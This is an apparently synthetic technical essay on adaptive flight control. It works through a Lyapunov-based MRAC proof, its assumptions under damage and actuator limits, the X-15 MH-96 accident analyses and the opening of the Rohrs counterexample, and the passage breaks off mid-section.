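# What verified adaptive control teaches about keeping learned controllers safe after damage

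## What an adaptive controller's stability proof promises, and what damage changes

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that studies controllers that change their own parameters while they run. A conventional autopilot multiplies its measurements by fixed numbers, called gains, which an engineer chose in advance. An adaptive autopilot also starts with chosen gains, but it keeps adjusting them by a fixed rule based on measured error. The field grew out of aviation in the 1950s. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) explains that high-performance aircraft met such varied conditions that constant gains would have confined them to a small part of their flight range.

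Some adaptive controllers come with a mathematical proof that the controlled machine stays stable. Sudden damage is a severe test of such a proof, because losing part of a wing, a rotor or a leg instantly changes the machine's dynamics. Engineers have flown adaptive controllers since the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s, and more recently they have trained neural networks to control damaged quadrotors and walking robots. These neural controllers, called learned policies, are trained rather than derived mathematically, and they usually have no stability proof. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a network that performs well after long training and must then control a system whose parameters have changed without warning. They list analyzing that situation, with guarantees, as an open problem.

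Whether a learned controller could share any of a proved controller's guarantees depends on what those guarantees are. The standard proof is short enough to work through in full on a small example.

### Feedback, plant and reference model

Feedback means that a controller measures what a machine is doing and uses the measurement to choose the next command. Engineers call the machine, together with its motors and control surfaces, the plant. The smallest useful plant has a single number x for its state (an aircraft's pitch rate, say, as a deviation from steady flight) and a single command u:

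x' = x + 2Lu

Here x' is the rate of change of x per second. The first term on the right makes the plant unstable, so with no command, any deviation doubles about every 0.7 seconds. Some real aircraft are unstable by design. Stein (2003) described the X-29, a research aircraft whose deviations could grow at six times this rate. The control effectiveness, L, is how much motion a given command produces. It equals 1 in the healthy plant, and damage lowers it.

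The controller combines the measured state with r, the pilot's command:

u = k1 x + k2 r

Putting this into the plant gives x' = (1 + 2L k1)x + 2L k2 r. The number in front of x is the pole. Deviations die out if the pole is negative and grow if it is positive.

A designer states the desired behaviour as a reference model, a simulated system that responds as the plant should:

xm' = −2xm + 2r

When the pilot sets r = 1, xm rises smoothly to 1 and covers nearly two thirds of the distance in half a second. Model reference adaptive control, or MRAC, adjusts k1 and k2 so that the plant follows this model. Comparing the two equations shows that an exact match requires 1 + 2L k1 = −2 and 2L k2 = 2, so the ideal gains are k1* = −3/(2L) and k2* = 1/L. For the healthy plant they are −1.5 and 1. An engineer who knew L could set these gains directly, but the adaptive controller has to adjust them without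 being given L.

### Deriving the adaptation law

Early designers adjusted a controller's gains by gradient descent on the squared error, a method known as the MIT rule. It sometimes made the loop unstable, particularly when the adjustment lagged behind the error. In the 1960s, as Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, several researchers instead started with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should never grow, and then looked for an adaptation law that would keep it from growing.

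Write e = x − xm for the tracking error, and d1 = k1 − k1* and d2 = k2 − k2* for the distances of the gains from their ideal values. With ideal gains the plant would match the reference model, so any mismatch comes from d1 and d2:

e' = −2e + 2L(d1 x + d2 r)

The first term shrinks the error and the second disturbs it. Nobody can measure d1 or d2, because the ideal gains depend on the unknown L. As a Lyapunov function, take

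V = ½e² + (L/g)(d1² + d2²)

where g is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. V is never negative, and it is zero only when the error is zero and both gains are ideal. Its rate of change has two parts. The error contributes

e e' = −2e² + 2Le(d1 x + d2 r)

and the gains contribute

(2L/g)(d1 k1' + d2 k2')

since the ideal gains are constant. The awkward term in the error's part contains the unmeasurable d1 and d2. But the designer is free to choose k1' and k2', and the choice

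k1' = −g e x and k2' = −g e r

turns the gains' part into −2Le(d1 x + d2 r), which cancels the awkward term exactly. What remains is

V' = −2e²

The law uses only e, x, r and the chosen g, all of which the controller has. *On Adaptive Control with Closed-loop Reference Models* (Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2013) proves the same result for any plant with one state, if the sign of its control effectiveness is known.

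Since V' is never positive, V cannot rise above its starting value, so e, d1 and d2 stay bounded. The reference state xm is bounded whenever r is, so x = xm + e is bounded too. The area under 2e² over all time cannot exceed the starting value of V, so the area under e² is finite. The error e also cannot change arbitrarily fast, because every signal in the formula for e' is bounded. By Barbalat's lemma, these two properties together imply that e tends to zero.

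### A sudden loss of effectiveness

Suppose the plant is tracking perfectly with ideal gains when damage cuts L from 1 to 0.25. The ideal gains jump from (−1.5, 1) to (−6, 4), but the actual gains are still at their old values, which put the pole at 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. The plant is now unstable, and its deviations double about every 2.8 seconds until the gains move far enough to stabilize it.

V also jumps. It was zero just before the damage, but now the gains are off by 4.5 and −3, so V is (0.25/g)(4.5² + 3²), or about 7.3/g. From then on the proof applies again with the new L, and V cannot exceed this new value. Because ½e² is part of V, the size of the error cannot exceed the square root of 14.6/g, which is about 3.8 at g = 1 and 0.38 at g = 100.

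For other degrees of damage the same calculation gives e² ≤ 6.5(1 − L)²/(Lg).

| L after damage | Ideal k1, k2 | Pole with the old gains | Error bound, g = 1 | Error bound, g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3, 2 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | −6, 4 | +0.25 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | −15, 10 | +0.7 | 7.3 | 0.73 |

Without adaptation, the plant can lose half its effectiveness and still be stable, but it becomes unstable if the remaining effectiveness, L, is below one third. The error bound has no such threshold and grows steadily as L falls, without limit as L approaches zero.

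A bound of 3.8 is of little use to a pilot whose command was 1, which makes a large g very tempting. Gibson and colleagues simulated the healthy plant of this example, x' = x + 2u, with a slower reference model and gains that started from zero. As they raised g from 1 to 10 and then 100, the plant followed the reference model more closely, but the gains oscillated more.

Fast adaptation can make the command oscillate in the damaged plant. If the pilot is holding r = 1 when L drops, the command needed to keep the plant there changes from u = −0.5 to u = −2. At g = 100 the error peaks at about 0.08, well inside the bound, but the command overshoots to about −3.5 and then oscillates around −2, about 1.6 times a second, for many cycles.

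The equations leave out the limits that hardware puts on such swings. In the NASA study *Adaptive Flight Control Design with Optimal Control Modification*, Burken, Nguyen and Griffin warn that fast adaptation can excite dynamics missing from the design model. They add that structural damage is exactly when fast adaptation is needed. Malisoff makes the same point in *Tracking and Parameter Identification for Model Reference Adaptive Control* and adds that the oscillations can require actuators to move faster than they are able to.

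One remedy, from Gibson and colleagues, is to feed the tracking error back into the reference model, so that xm moves towards the plant while the plant moves towards xm. In their simulations at g = 100, this removed the fast oscillations. But very strong feedback made the reference model itself swing away from the response the designer wanted. A small tracking error is then weaker evidence that the plant is responding as intended, because the reference model it follows has changed.

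### Four different guarantees

Engineers often use "stable" for results that differ greatly in strength. The proof above establishes only some of them.

Boundedness is the weakest. No signal grows without limit, but the limit may be larger than the machine can survive.

The proof guarantees that the error e converges to zero, but not by any particular time. At g = 1, the area under e² is at most 3.7, so the error can be above 1 for at most 3.7 seconds in total, though the proof allows some of those seconds to come late. The error can be above 0.1 for at most about six minutes in total. *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation* (2020) states that in practice engineers learn only about the loop's ultimate stability from Lyapunov analysis.

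A bound on the transient limits how large the error can get before it settles. After damage, this guarantee matters most, since an aircraft can break up or hit the ground well before then. The figures of 3.8 and 0.38 are bounds of this kind, but calculating them requires the new L and the distance of the gains from their new ideal values, which nobody knows in flight. In advance, an engineer can at best calculate the bound for the worst damage the design is meant to cover.

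The proof does not establish the last guarantee, identification, which is that the gains converge to their ideal values. V' contains only the error e, so once e is zero, V stops falling and the gains stop moving, whatever their values.

In the damaged plant, the gains can settle far from their ideal values. If the pilot holds r = 1 throughout, with no limit on the command, the reference state is also 1, so x − r equals e. Subtracting one adaptation law from the other then gives (k1 − k2)' = −g e², which together with V' = −2e² determines the final gains. They are about (−2.79, 0.79) for any value of g, while the ideal gains are (−6, 4). The plant still holds x = 1 perfectly, so the error can't be detected from tracking. But the plant's pole is about −0.4 instead of the reference model's −2, so it would at first respond to the next command about five times too slowly.

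Suppose a second failure halves L again, to 0.125. If the gains had reached (−6, 4), the pole would be −0.5 and the plant would stay stable without further adaptation. With the gains at (−2.79, 0.79), the pole is +0.3 and the plant is unstable again. The error bound at g = 1 is also worse, 5.8 instead of 3.6. Perfect tracking after one failure therefore doesn't show that the controller is ready for another.

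The input lacked persistent excitation, meaning it did not vary enough for the controller to identify every unknown parameter. The exact condition concerns the signals that multiply the unknown gains, here x and r. There must be a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every pair of weights w1 and w2 with w1² + w2² = 1, the integral of (w1 x + w2 r)² over any window of length T is at least α. With a constant command, x approaches r, so x − r approaches zero and the condition fails. The controller learns about the sum of its two gains but almost nothing about their difference. A command that keeps oscillating satisfies the condition because x lags behind r, so the two signals never converge. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) illustrates the problem with two different systems that settle at the same level under a constant input, so observing that level cannot distinguish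 them.

Engineers can supply the variety deliberately. Designs that depend on estimated parameters typically add a probing signal to the normal command, according to *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026). That paper also shows that the probing cannot fade on a fixed schedule, because if it dies away before the estimates have converged, they never will. *Bridging Model Reference Adaptive Control and Data Informativity* (2025) proves that the gains reach a set of ideal values, if one exists, when the designer shapes the input to be informative. On a damaged aircraft, probing shakes a machine that may already be close to its limits.

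Annaswamy and Fradkov regard it as a strength that tracking doesn't depend on identification, because the controller behaves acceptably before it has learned anything. They are right for a single failure, but this independence has a drawback when failures repeat or disturbances occur. Their survey describes bursting, in which a loop without persistent excitation tracks with little error for a while and then has a short, large spike in error.

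### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation assumed that ideal gains exist, which is called the matching condition. In a plant with one state, this condition holds for every L except zero, where −3/(2L) is undefined and commands have no effect.

Plants with more states are less forgiving. Write Ap for the matrix that describes how the plant moves by itself and bp for the direction in which the command pushes it, with Am and bm for the same things in the reference model. The condition is then

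Ap + bp θ*ᵀ = Am and bp k* = bm

for some fixed gains θ* and k*. A single command pushes the state in a single direction, so gains can cancel only the changes that lie along it. An elevator can make up for a change in how an aircraft pitches. It cannot stop the roll that follows the loss of a wingtip. For plants that switch between modes, *MRAC with Memory for Switched Linear Systems* (2023) assumes matching separately for each mode. Applied to damage, that amounts to an assumption about every kind of failure the machine may suffer.

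With more control surfaces, a controller can cancel the effects of damage in more directions. Burken and colleagues used a model of the F-18 fighter in which aileron, elevator and rudder commands act on the roll, pitch and yaw rates, so the controller can cancel the effect of damage on those three rates. Their equations contain a second unknown term for the effect of damage on angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed and other slower quantities, but the control law has no means of cancelling that term.

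They simulated two kinds of failure, each 13 seconds into a 40-second run. The first moved the aircraft's centre of gravity aft, which changed the aircraft's own dynamics. Without adaptation the aircraft stayed stable but overshot twice, while the adaptive controller brought the response close to the commanded pitch rate by the third stick input. The second failure jammed the left half of the horizontal tail 2.5 degrees from its normal position. The bank and sideslip angles returned to level with adaptation but stayed at 10 and 8 degrees without it. Adaptation therefore helped with moderate failures that left the aircraft controllable, but these runs did not test what happens when matching fails outright. Other researchers have since proved versions of the theorem for damaged aircraft, and those proofs also depend on assumptions about which kinds of damage are possible.

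Exact matching may not always be necessary, although the classical proof requires it. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) proves a theorem about where the gains end up, and the theorem's conditions can hold even if the matching equations have no solution.

The controller must also have the right sign for L. If damage or a crossed connection made L negative, the adaptation law would push the gains the wrong way. The two terms that cancelled in the proof would then add together, and V could grow. Some methods work without the sign, but Annaswamy and Fradkov note that such relaxations can reduce robustness because they tend to rely on very high gains. When the commands have limits, the sign alone is not enough. In *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019), Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues assume that each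 actuator's effectiveness is positive and stays above a known minimum, which excludes the complete loss of any actuator.

The proof also requires the controller to measure x, because the law multiplies the error by x. In a larger plant, the controller has to measure every state. Versions of the theorem exist for plants with fewer sensors, but they need further assumptions. Typically, the designer must know how many states the plant has, and any internal motion that the sensors don't detect must die out by itself. Damage that disables a sensor or adds a new mode of vibration can break these assumptions even if the actuators still work perfectly.

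The proof also assumes that the damage happens all at once. L is constant after the drop, so the derivatives of the ideal gains did not appear in V'. If L keeps changing, as it might while a torn surface goes on tearing, V' gains extra terms that can have either sign. In a series of sudden drops, each drop can raise V again. If the drops come faster than the falling error can bring V down, the proof does not rule out V continuing to grow. One approach to abrupt changes is to run several plant models in parallel. The controller switches to whichever model currently predicts best and then fine-tunes it.

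Finally, the equation for the plant is supposed to be complete. Add a small unknown disturbance v, such as turbulence, to the right-hand side, and the result changes to

V' = −2e² + ev

This is certain to be negative only while the error is larger than half the disturbance. When tracking is good, V can rise and the gains can drift with little sign of it in the error, which engineers call parameter drift. Unmodelled dynamics such as delay and structural vibration can have a worse effect and make the loop unstable.

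The usual protection is projection, which keeps the gains within preset limits. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that with projection all signals stay bounded from any starting state, even with certain kinds of unmodelled dynamics. They concede that their condition for time delay in effect requires a plant that is stable without control, which the plant in this example is not.

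With projection, the designer must again foresee the damage, because the ideal gains must lie inside the preset limits. A designer who planned for L no lower than 0.5 could cap the combined size of the two gains (the square root of k1² + k2²) at 3.6. At L = 0.25, the ideal gains have a combined size of 7.2, so the controller could never reach them.

### Actuator limits and the recoverable set

So far the command u has had no limit. A control surface has end stops, so we now limit u to between −1 and 1. The strongest push against a positive x is then 2L, and x falls only if it is smaller than 2L. The healthy plant, with L = 1, can recover from any state with |x| below 2, but once L is 0.25 it can recover only from states with |x| below 0.5.

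A plant's recoverable set is the set of states from which some allowed command can still bring it back. Outside that set, x keeps growing even under full opposite command, so no controller can recover the plant, whether it is hand-designed, learned or a human pilot. Stein argues more generally that an unstable system with bounded control can be stable only locally, whether the bound is on an actuator's travel or its speed. His example is the Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter that crashed on landing in 1989 during one of its first test flights. Reports at the time blamed how its control laws behaved when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

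Before the damage, the plant holding x = 1 was halfway to the edge of its recoverable set. When L drops to 0.25, the set shrinks and no longer contains x = 1. Even if the controller immediately applies full opposite command, x passes 2 after 1.1 seconds. The matching condition holds throughout this failure. Ideal gains exist, but they require a command of −2, and the actuator is limited to −1.

A particular controller can fail to recover a plant that is inside the recoverable set. If x and xm are both 0.45 at the moment of damage and the pilot's command is zero, some allowed command could save the plant, but the adaptive controller with g = 1 loses it. x drifts past 0.5 in less than half a second, when k1 has moved by less than 0.04 and the controller's command is only about three quarters of its permitted size.

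At g = 100, adaptation is quick enough that the state peaks at about 0.46 and returns. For most of the return, the command sits at its limit while the error persists, and the law keeps adjusting k1 even though a larger gain can't help. By the time x is back near zero, k1 has reached about −26, more than four times its ideal value of −6. A gain of that size does no harm in the bare equations, but it is dangerous in a machine with delay or flexible structure.

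Gaudio and colleagues deal with this runaway by having the controller calculate how much of its command the limits cut off. They treat the missing part as a known disturbance and correct the adaptation law for it, so that the gains respond only to error caused by wrong gains. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the original. For plants that are stable by themselves, boundedness still holds from every starting state. For unstable plants, *Safe and Stable Adaptive Control for a Class of Dynamic Systems* (2023) proves boundedness only from a limited region of starting states, called a domain of attraction. That region cannot extend beyond the recoverable set, and as the example shows, it may be much smaller.

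Aircraft engineers estimate regions of this kind for whole vehicles. Crespo, Kenny and colleagues, working with NASA, define a "safely recoverable flight envelope" as the states from which a given control strategy can safely return an aircraft to stable, wings-level flight. This envelope depends on the strategy, so it corresponds to the controller's own region rather than the larger recoverable set.

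The limits also restrict what a pilot can ask for. Holding the damaged plant at any level x takes a control input of −2x, so x = 0.4 is still possible and x = 1 is not, whatever the gains. MRAC as derived here cannot lower its own target. Its reference model still responds to r = 1 as it did before the damage, so a person or another part of the system has to reduce r.

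## The X-15 and its self-adjusting autopilot, 1961 to 1967

The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber carried it to about 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15 then climbed under rocket power, sometimes to the edge of space, and glided to a landing about 12 minutes after release. Over the programme, the pressure of the oncoming air on its control surfaces ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot, which changed how effective the surfaces were. A gain that suited one part of a flight could therefore be far too low or too high for another.

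Two of the three X-15s had dampers with fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, an adaptive autopilot that Honeywell had first developed for the X-20 spaceplane. The MH-96 flew on the X-15-3 from 20 December 1961 and had no stability proof. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the adaptation was to blame and whether a controller with a stability proof would have saved the aircraft.

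### How the MH-96 set its gains

In pitch, the MH-96's reference model was a circuit that turned the pilot's stick position into a desired pitch rate, which approached its final value with a time constant of half a second. In roll, the time constant was a third of a second. The autopilot multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by a large gain to command the control surfaces. With a large enough gain, the aircraft follows the model closely whatever its own dynamics are.

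But every real loop has some delay, which makes it oscillate if its gain is too high. The gain at which oscillation begins is the critical gain, and the MH-96 searched for it continuously. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a device called the gain changer, which monitored the size of the oscillation in the loop. It raised the gain while the oscillation was below a preset level and lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded that level. The loop was therefore meant to run with a small, permanent oscillation, faster than the aircraft's natural motion but slower than its structural vibrations.

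The plant from the previous section, x' = x + 2Lu, shows why this works. Suppose the command is u = K(xm − x) and reaches the plant a tenth of a second late. The loop is then stable when 2LK is between 1 and about 15, and at the upper limit it oscillates 2.4 times a second. The critical gain is therefore about 7.5/L, which is 7.5 for the healthy plant and 30 when L is 0.25. A controller that keeps K at its critical value keeps LK constant, so it compensates for a change in L without measuring it.

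A high gain also gives some protection before the controller adapts. If K is 7.5 when damage occurs, the plant stays stable until L falls below about 0.07. A rise in L, however, is dangerous. A gain of 30 suits a plant with L = 0.25, but if L returns to 1, the gain is four times the critical value and the loop is unstable until the gain changer lowers the gain. L rose in this way whenever the X-15 descended from high altitude into thicker air.

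The MH-96's gain changer responded only to oscillation at certain frequencies, whereas MRAC responds to the tracking error, as its Lyapunov proof requires. Anything that hid or imitated the oscillation could therefore move the MH-96's gain in the wrong direction.

### What 65 flights showed

NASA's review covers 65 flights with the MH-96, up to 354,200 feet. The aircraft responded to the stick in nearly the same way at essentially all flight conditions where the control surfaces were effective, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data to achieve this. Pilots found the greatest benefit outside the atmosphere and on re-entry, where the high gain damped out oscillations before the air became dense. In denser air they rated the MH-96 and the fixed-gain system about equally, because both damped the aircraft well enough that pilots did not notice the difference.

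The aircraft also flew with several changes to its shape. Engineers removed the lower part of its tail fin, fitted a distorted horizontal stabilizer (the movable tail surface) from another X-15, and coated one stabilizer with half an inch of heat-resistant material. Neither stabilizer change noticeably affected its handling. In a simulator, engineers altered the aircraft's stability until nobody could fly it unaided, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling. These results are good evidence that the MH-96 could tolerate a wrong aerodynamic model, but weaker evidence about damage, because every change tested in flight was in place before take-off.

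Pilots missed most of the electronic failures that occurred in flight. Each axis had two channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other acted to make up the missing gain. This compensation kept the aircraft flying well, but it also removed the pilot's main sign that something had broken. Two persistent failures affected performance, and a pilot noticed one of them. Maintenance technicians found another eight after the aircraft had landed.

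In practice the gain was often not at its critical value. Pilot activity, turbulence and electrical noise could all trigger the gain changer as if they were oscillation, causing it to cut the gain. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the system so much that the pilot switched to manual control of the reaction jets, the small rockets that turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for its control surfaces. The MH-96 normally operated these jets automatically, engaging them based on the gain, so a false reduction in gain could interrupt them too.

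Gains that were too high caused worse problems. The mechanical linkage had some slack, or hysteresis, so small movements of the servos (the actuators that carried out the autopilot's commands) did not always reach the control surfaces. During re-entry, the gain could stay at its maximum after the surfaces had regained their effectiveness, because the slack hid the oscillation that should have triggered a reduction. When a disturbance took up the slack, the loop was already unstable. Engineers reduced the resulting shaking by slowing the servos and making the gain changer cut the gain faster.

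Structural vibration caused another problem. Before the MH-96 flew, the X-15's low-gain dampers had set its horizontal stabilizers vibrating in flight. The MH-96 had much higher gains and needed a deep notch filter, which removes signals in a narrow band of frequencies. The filter also delayed signals at lower frequencies, and the delay produced limit cycles, which are self-sustaining oscillations of steady size. Engineers compromised by allowing more gain at the structural frequencies and lowering the whole range of gains.

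The control surfaces also could not move faster than 26 degrees per second. The horizontal stabilizers controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no speed available for roll. This happened on two flights, and each time the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll. NASA found that the pilot's large, slow commands had saturated the electronics and kept the gain changer from detecting the faster oscillation. The gain rose past its critical value, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, after which it sustained itself.

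### The loss of flight 3-65-97

On its last flight, the X-15-3 carried several experiments, including a probe in its right wingtip that had never operated on a high-altitude flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of what followed.

The B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor driving the probe began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights showed Adams that the flight computer and instruments were malfunctioning. As he rocked the wings for an experiment, he exceeded the planned bank angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers.

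Near the top of the climb, at roughly 265,000 feet, the nose was about 15 degrees off course. Adams then took direct control of the reaction jets with a separate stick. He did not correct the heading, and his inputs suggest he misread his main attitude instrument, which could show different quantities on the same needles. Ground controllers kept telling him his heading was good. The drift resumed and continued until the aircraft was flying sideways, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin.

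The aircraft was then travelling at about five times the speed of sound. After three turns, Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but he was upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the control surfaces began to swing back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, which prevented him from recovering further. By 10:34:54, after loads of about 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, the aircraft was breaking up near 65,000 feet, where the air is about twelve times as dense as at 118,000 feet.

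Barshi and colleagues name two causal factors. Managers had not required environmental testing of the experimental equipment, and neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control warned Adams that he might have control problems and false data. They judge that the flight could very probably have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared. They add that Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required.

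### The case for a controller with a proof

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether modern adaptive control would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They had no recorded flight data from the accident, so they worked from an account based on the radio transcript. They represented the electrical disturbance as the right horizontal stabilizer suddenly losing 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight.

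The simulated aircraft reproduced much of the accident. Its heading drifted and paused near 15 degrees, it left its planned path near the top of the climb, and it went into a rapid spin. The MH-96's gain changer then entered a limit cycle and could not settle on a suitable gain. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one did not rock its wings excessively and never recovered from its spin. The researchers suggest that the spin probably continued because their controller lacked the recovery techniques Adams used.

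They then replaced the MH-96 with what they called a "provably correct" design, which had a fixed-gain controller for each of ten points along the planned flight and added MRAC to deal with lost control effectiveness. It measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 and allowed for coupling between the axes. With the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft completed its flight almost as well as an undamaged one, although its control surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits. The researchers concluded that with such a controller all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

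The comparison shows that the new controller can handle a large, sudden loss on one surface in this model. Whether that explains the accident depends on the assumed failure, and the timeline does not fit it well. The simulated loss lasted for the rest of the flight, but the electrical disturbance ended at 10:33:53, eight seconds before Adams reported the spin and 44 seconds before the surfaces began to oscillate.

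### The case against the filters

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) used reconstructed flight data, along with analysis and simulation of the MH-96. In a 2017 paper, Orr and Dennehy blamed the structural filters, whose designers had not accounted for rate saturation in the servos, and concluded that the adaptation was not a causal factor.

A filter's delay may be harmless while the actuators keep up, but when a command moves faster than an actuator can, the actuator's rate saturates and adds more delay, which grows with the size of the movement. Suppose an actuator limited to 26 degrees per second receives a command that swings 4 degrees each way once a second. The command moves at no more than about 25 degrees per second, so the actuator can follow it. If the swing grows to 15 degrees each way, the command moves at up to 94 degrees per second. The actuator then traces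 a triangular wave that reaches only 6.5 degrees each way and lags the command by about 0.18 seconds, or 64 degrees of a 360-degree cycle.

With the same gain, a loop can be stable after a small disturbance and oscillate indefinitely after a large one. An engineer who tests the filters only with small signals would miss this. The last moments of flight 3-65-97 fit this pattern, since an aircraft coming out of a spin needs large movements of its control surfaces.

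Fixed-gain systems can oscillate too. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported a limit cycle, mainly in roll, with the X-15's ordinary, non-adaptive dampers when their gains and the air pressure were high. Those earlier oscillations did not destroy an aircraft.

Even under the 2017 conclusion, the MH-96 was partly responsible. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destructive oscillation to the autopilot as a whole, including its filters and servos as well as the gain changer. The contributing factors, which they list separately from the causal ones, include the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and the design of its adaptive gain control, which allowed an autopilot failure to interfere with the pilot's control. A system that always adjusts toward the highest gain it can use also has little margin for an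 unexpected delay, even if its gain changer works perfectly.

In its 1971 review, NASA had already attributed the loss of control after the spin to the problem seen on the two earlier flights, in which saturation in one axis removed control in the other. The evidence for rate saturation in the last 17 seconds is therefore strong, whatever part the gain changer played.

### Did the proof include the rate limit?

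The 2008 redesign limits how far each control surface can move but not how fast. Its saturation function caps commands at a maximum deflection, and its adaptation law uses a method from 1994 to ignore the part of the tracking error that the cap causes. Gaudio and colleagues, who include two of the redesign's three authors, state that the 1994 work and several later extensions do not address rate saturation.

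The redesign cites Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* for its stability proof. They prove that all signals stay bounded, from any starting state, if the aircraft's speed and altitude change slowly enough and the design points are close enough together. The equations in the theorem contain no actuator limits. The researchers added deflection limits only in their simulation, where one surface of an X-15 lost 20% of its effectiveness.

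The later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), kept the same restriction. Its controller accommodates "actuator magnitude saturation" but not rate limits. *Indirect Adaptive Control for Systems with Input Rate Saturation* (Kahveci and Ioannou), presented at the same 2008 conference, had already given an adaptive design for rate limits, but only for plants that are stable on their own.

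Like the proof, the simulation left out the rate limit, although a simulation can include effects that a proof omits. The details are in Dydek (2007), *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, the master's thesis behind the 2008 paper.

| Feature | The X-15-3 in 1967 | The simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum surface speed | 26 degrees per second | No limit |
| Structural notch filter | Fitted, and added delay | Left out |
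| Servo between autopilot and surface | Had its own speed limit | A constant gain |
| Reaction jets | Turned the aircraft at high altitude | Left out |
| Failure | Electrical disturbance that ended before the spin | 80% loss on one surface that never ended |

Dydek left out the filter because it was there to suppress structural vibration and the simulated aircraft was perfectly rigid. But the 2017 paper attributes the limit cycle to that filter and the servo's rate limit. With the actuator values given, a sudden one-degree command would also move a simulated stabilizer at up to about 260 degrees per second, ten times the real limit. The simulated MH-96 did enter a limit cycle, but that cycle cannot have been the one the 2017 paper describes.

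The simulation therefore does not show which of the two explanations is correct, and the proof does not apply once the aircraft's control surfaces are moving at their maximum speed. The redesigned controller might still have prevented the spin, or made smaller demands on the surfaces afterwards. Testing this would require repeating the simulation with the real rate limit, the filter's delay and a disturbance that ends before the spin.

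A rate limit can reverse a result of this kind. Gaudio and colleagues simulated an F-16 fighter that had lost 75% of its pitching moment coefficient, a measure of how strongly aerodynamic forces turn the nose up or down. An adaptive controller, proven stable for actuators without limits, commanded control surface speeds above 200 degrees per second, but the actuator could reach only 60. When they enforced that limit, the control loop became unstable. With an adaptation law corrected for both kinds of saturation, the aircraft stayed stable and followed the pitch command better than it did with fixed gains.

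Dydek's own tests also show that a guarantee proved for a linear plant can fail in a nonlinear simulation of the aircraft. The proof covers any partial loss of effectiveness and any speed of adaptation. In the full simulation, at 60,000 feet and 2.6 times the speed of sound, the adaptive controller tolerated much larger losses than the fixed-gain one, but it still failed when losses were severe enough. It was particularly vulnerable to delay, so Dydek advised against fast adaptation.

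Other researchers have used the accident to argue for robustness, meaning tolerance of effects that the design model leaves out. One of them, Hovakimyan, helped develop L1 adaptive control, which filters the adaptive correction before it reaches the actuators. In lecture slides, Hovakimyan attributes the crash to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". "Non-robust" fits the evidence better than "stable", since nobody had proved the MH-96 stable and it had already gone unstable on earlier flights.

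The theorem Gaudio and colleagues proved in 2019 includes both limits, but for an unstable aircraft it holds only for a restricted set of starting states and for small enough commands. To apply it to flight 3-65-97, an engineer would have to show that an X-15 upside down in a dive at nearly five times the speed of sound was still inside that set.

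## The Rohrs counterexample and its repetition in flight

The X-15's autopilot had no stability proof. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several adaptive controllers stable from any starting state. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, then simulated one of these controllers on a plant with slightly more dynamics than its proof allowed. The controller's gains drifted until the loop became unstable. Engineers call this the Rohrs counterexample. In 2011, a group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California published a version flown on a real aircraft.

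### The 1982 simulation

A transfer function describes how a linear system responds to a sinusoid at each frequency: how much it enlarges or shrinks the signal, and how much it delays it. Rohrs and colleagues used the plant

y = [2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

where u is the command, y is the measured output and s stands for taking the rate of change. The designer knows only about the first factor, which is the one-state plant y' = −y + 2u. The second factor is the unmodelled dynamics, and it looks harmless. It leaves constant signals unchanged, it hardly oscillates, and its own deviations die out about 15 times faster than those of the first factor. For slow signals it acts like a delay of about 0.13 seconds.

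The reference model was ym' = −3ym + 3r. The controller was u = k1 y + k2 r, with the adaptation law k1' = −e y and k2' = −e r, where e = y − ym. For the plant the designer assumed, the ideal gains are k1 = −1 and k2 = 1.5, and the Lyapunov proof is valid. The simulation started close to these gains, at k1 = −0.65 and k2 = 1.14.

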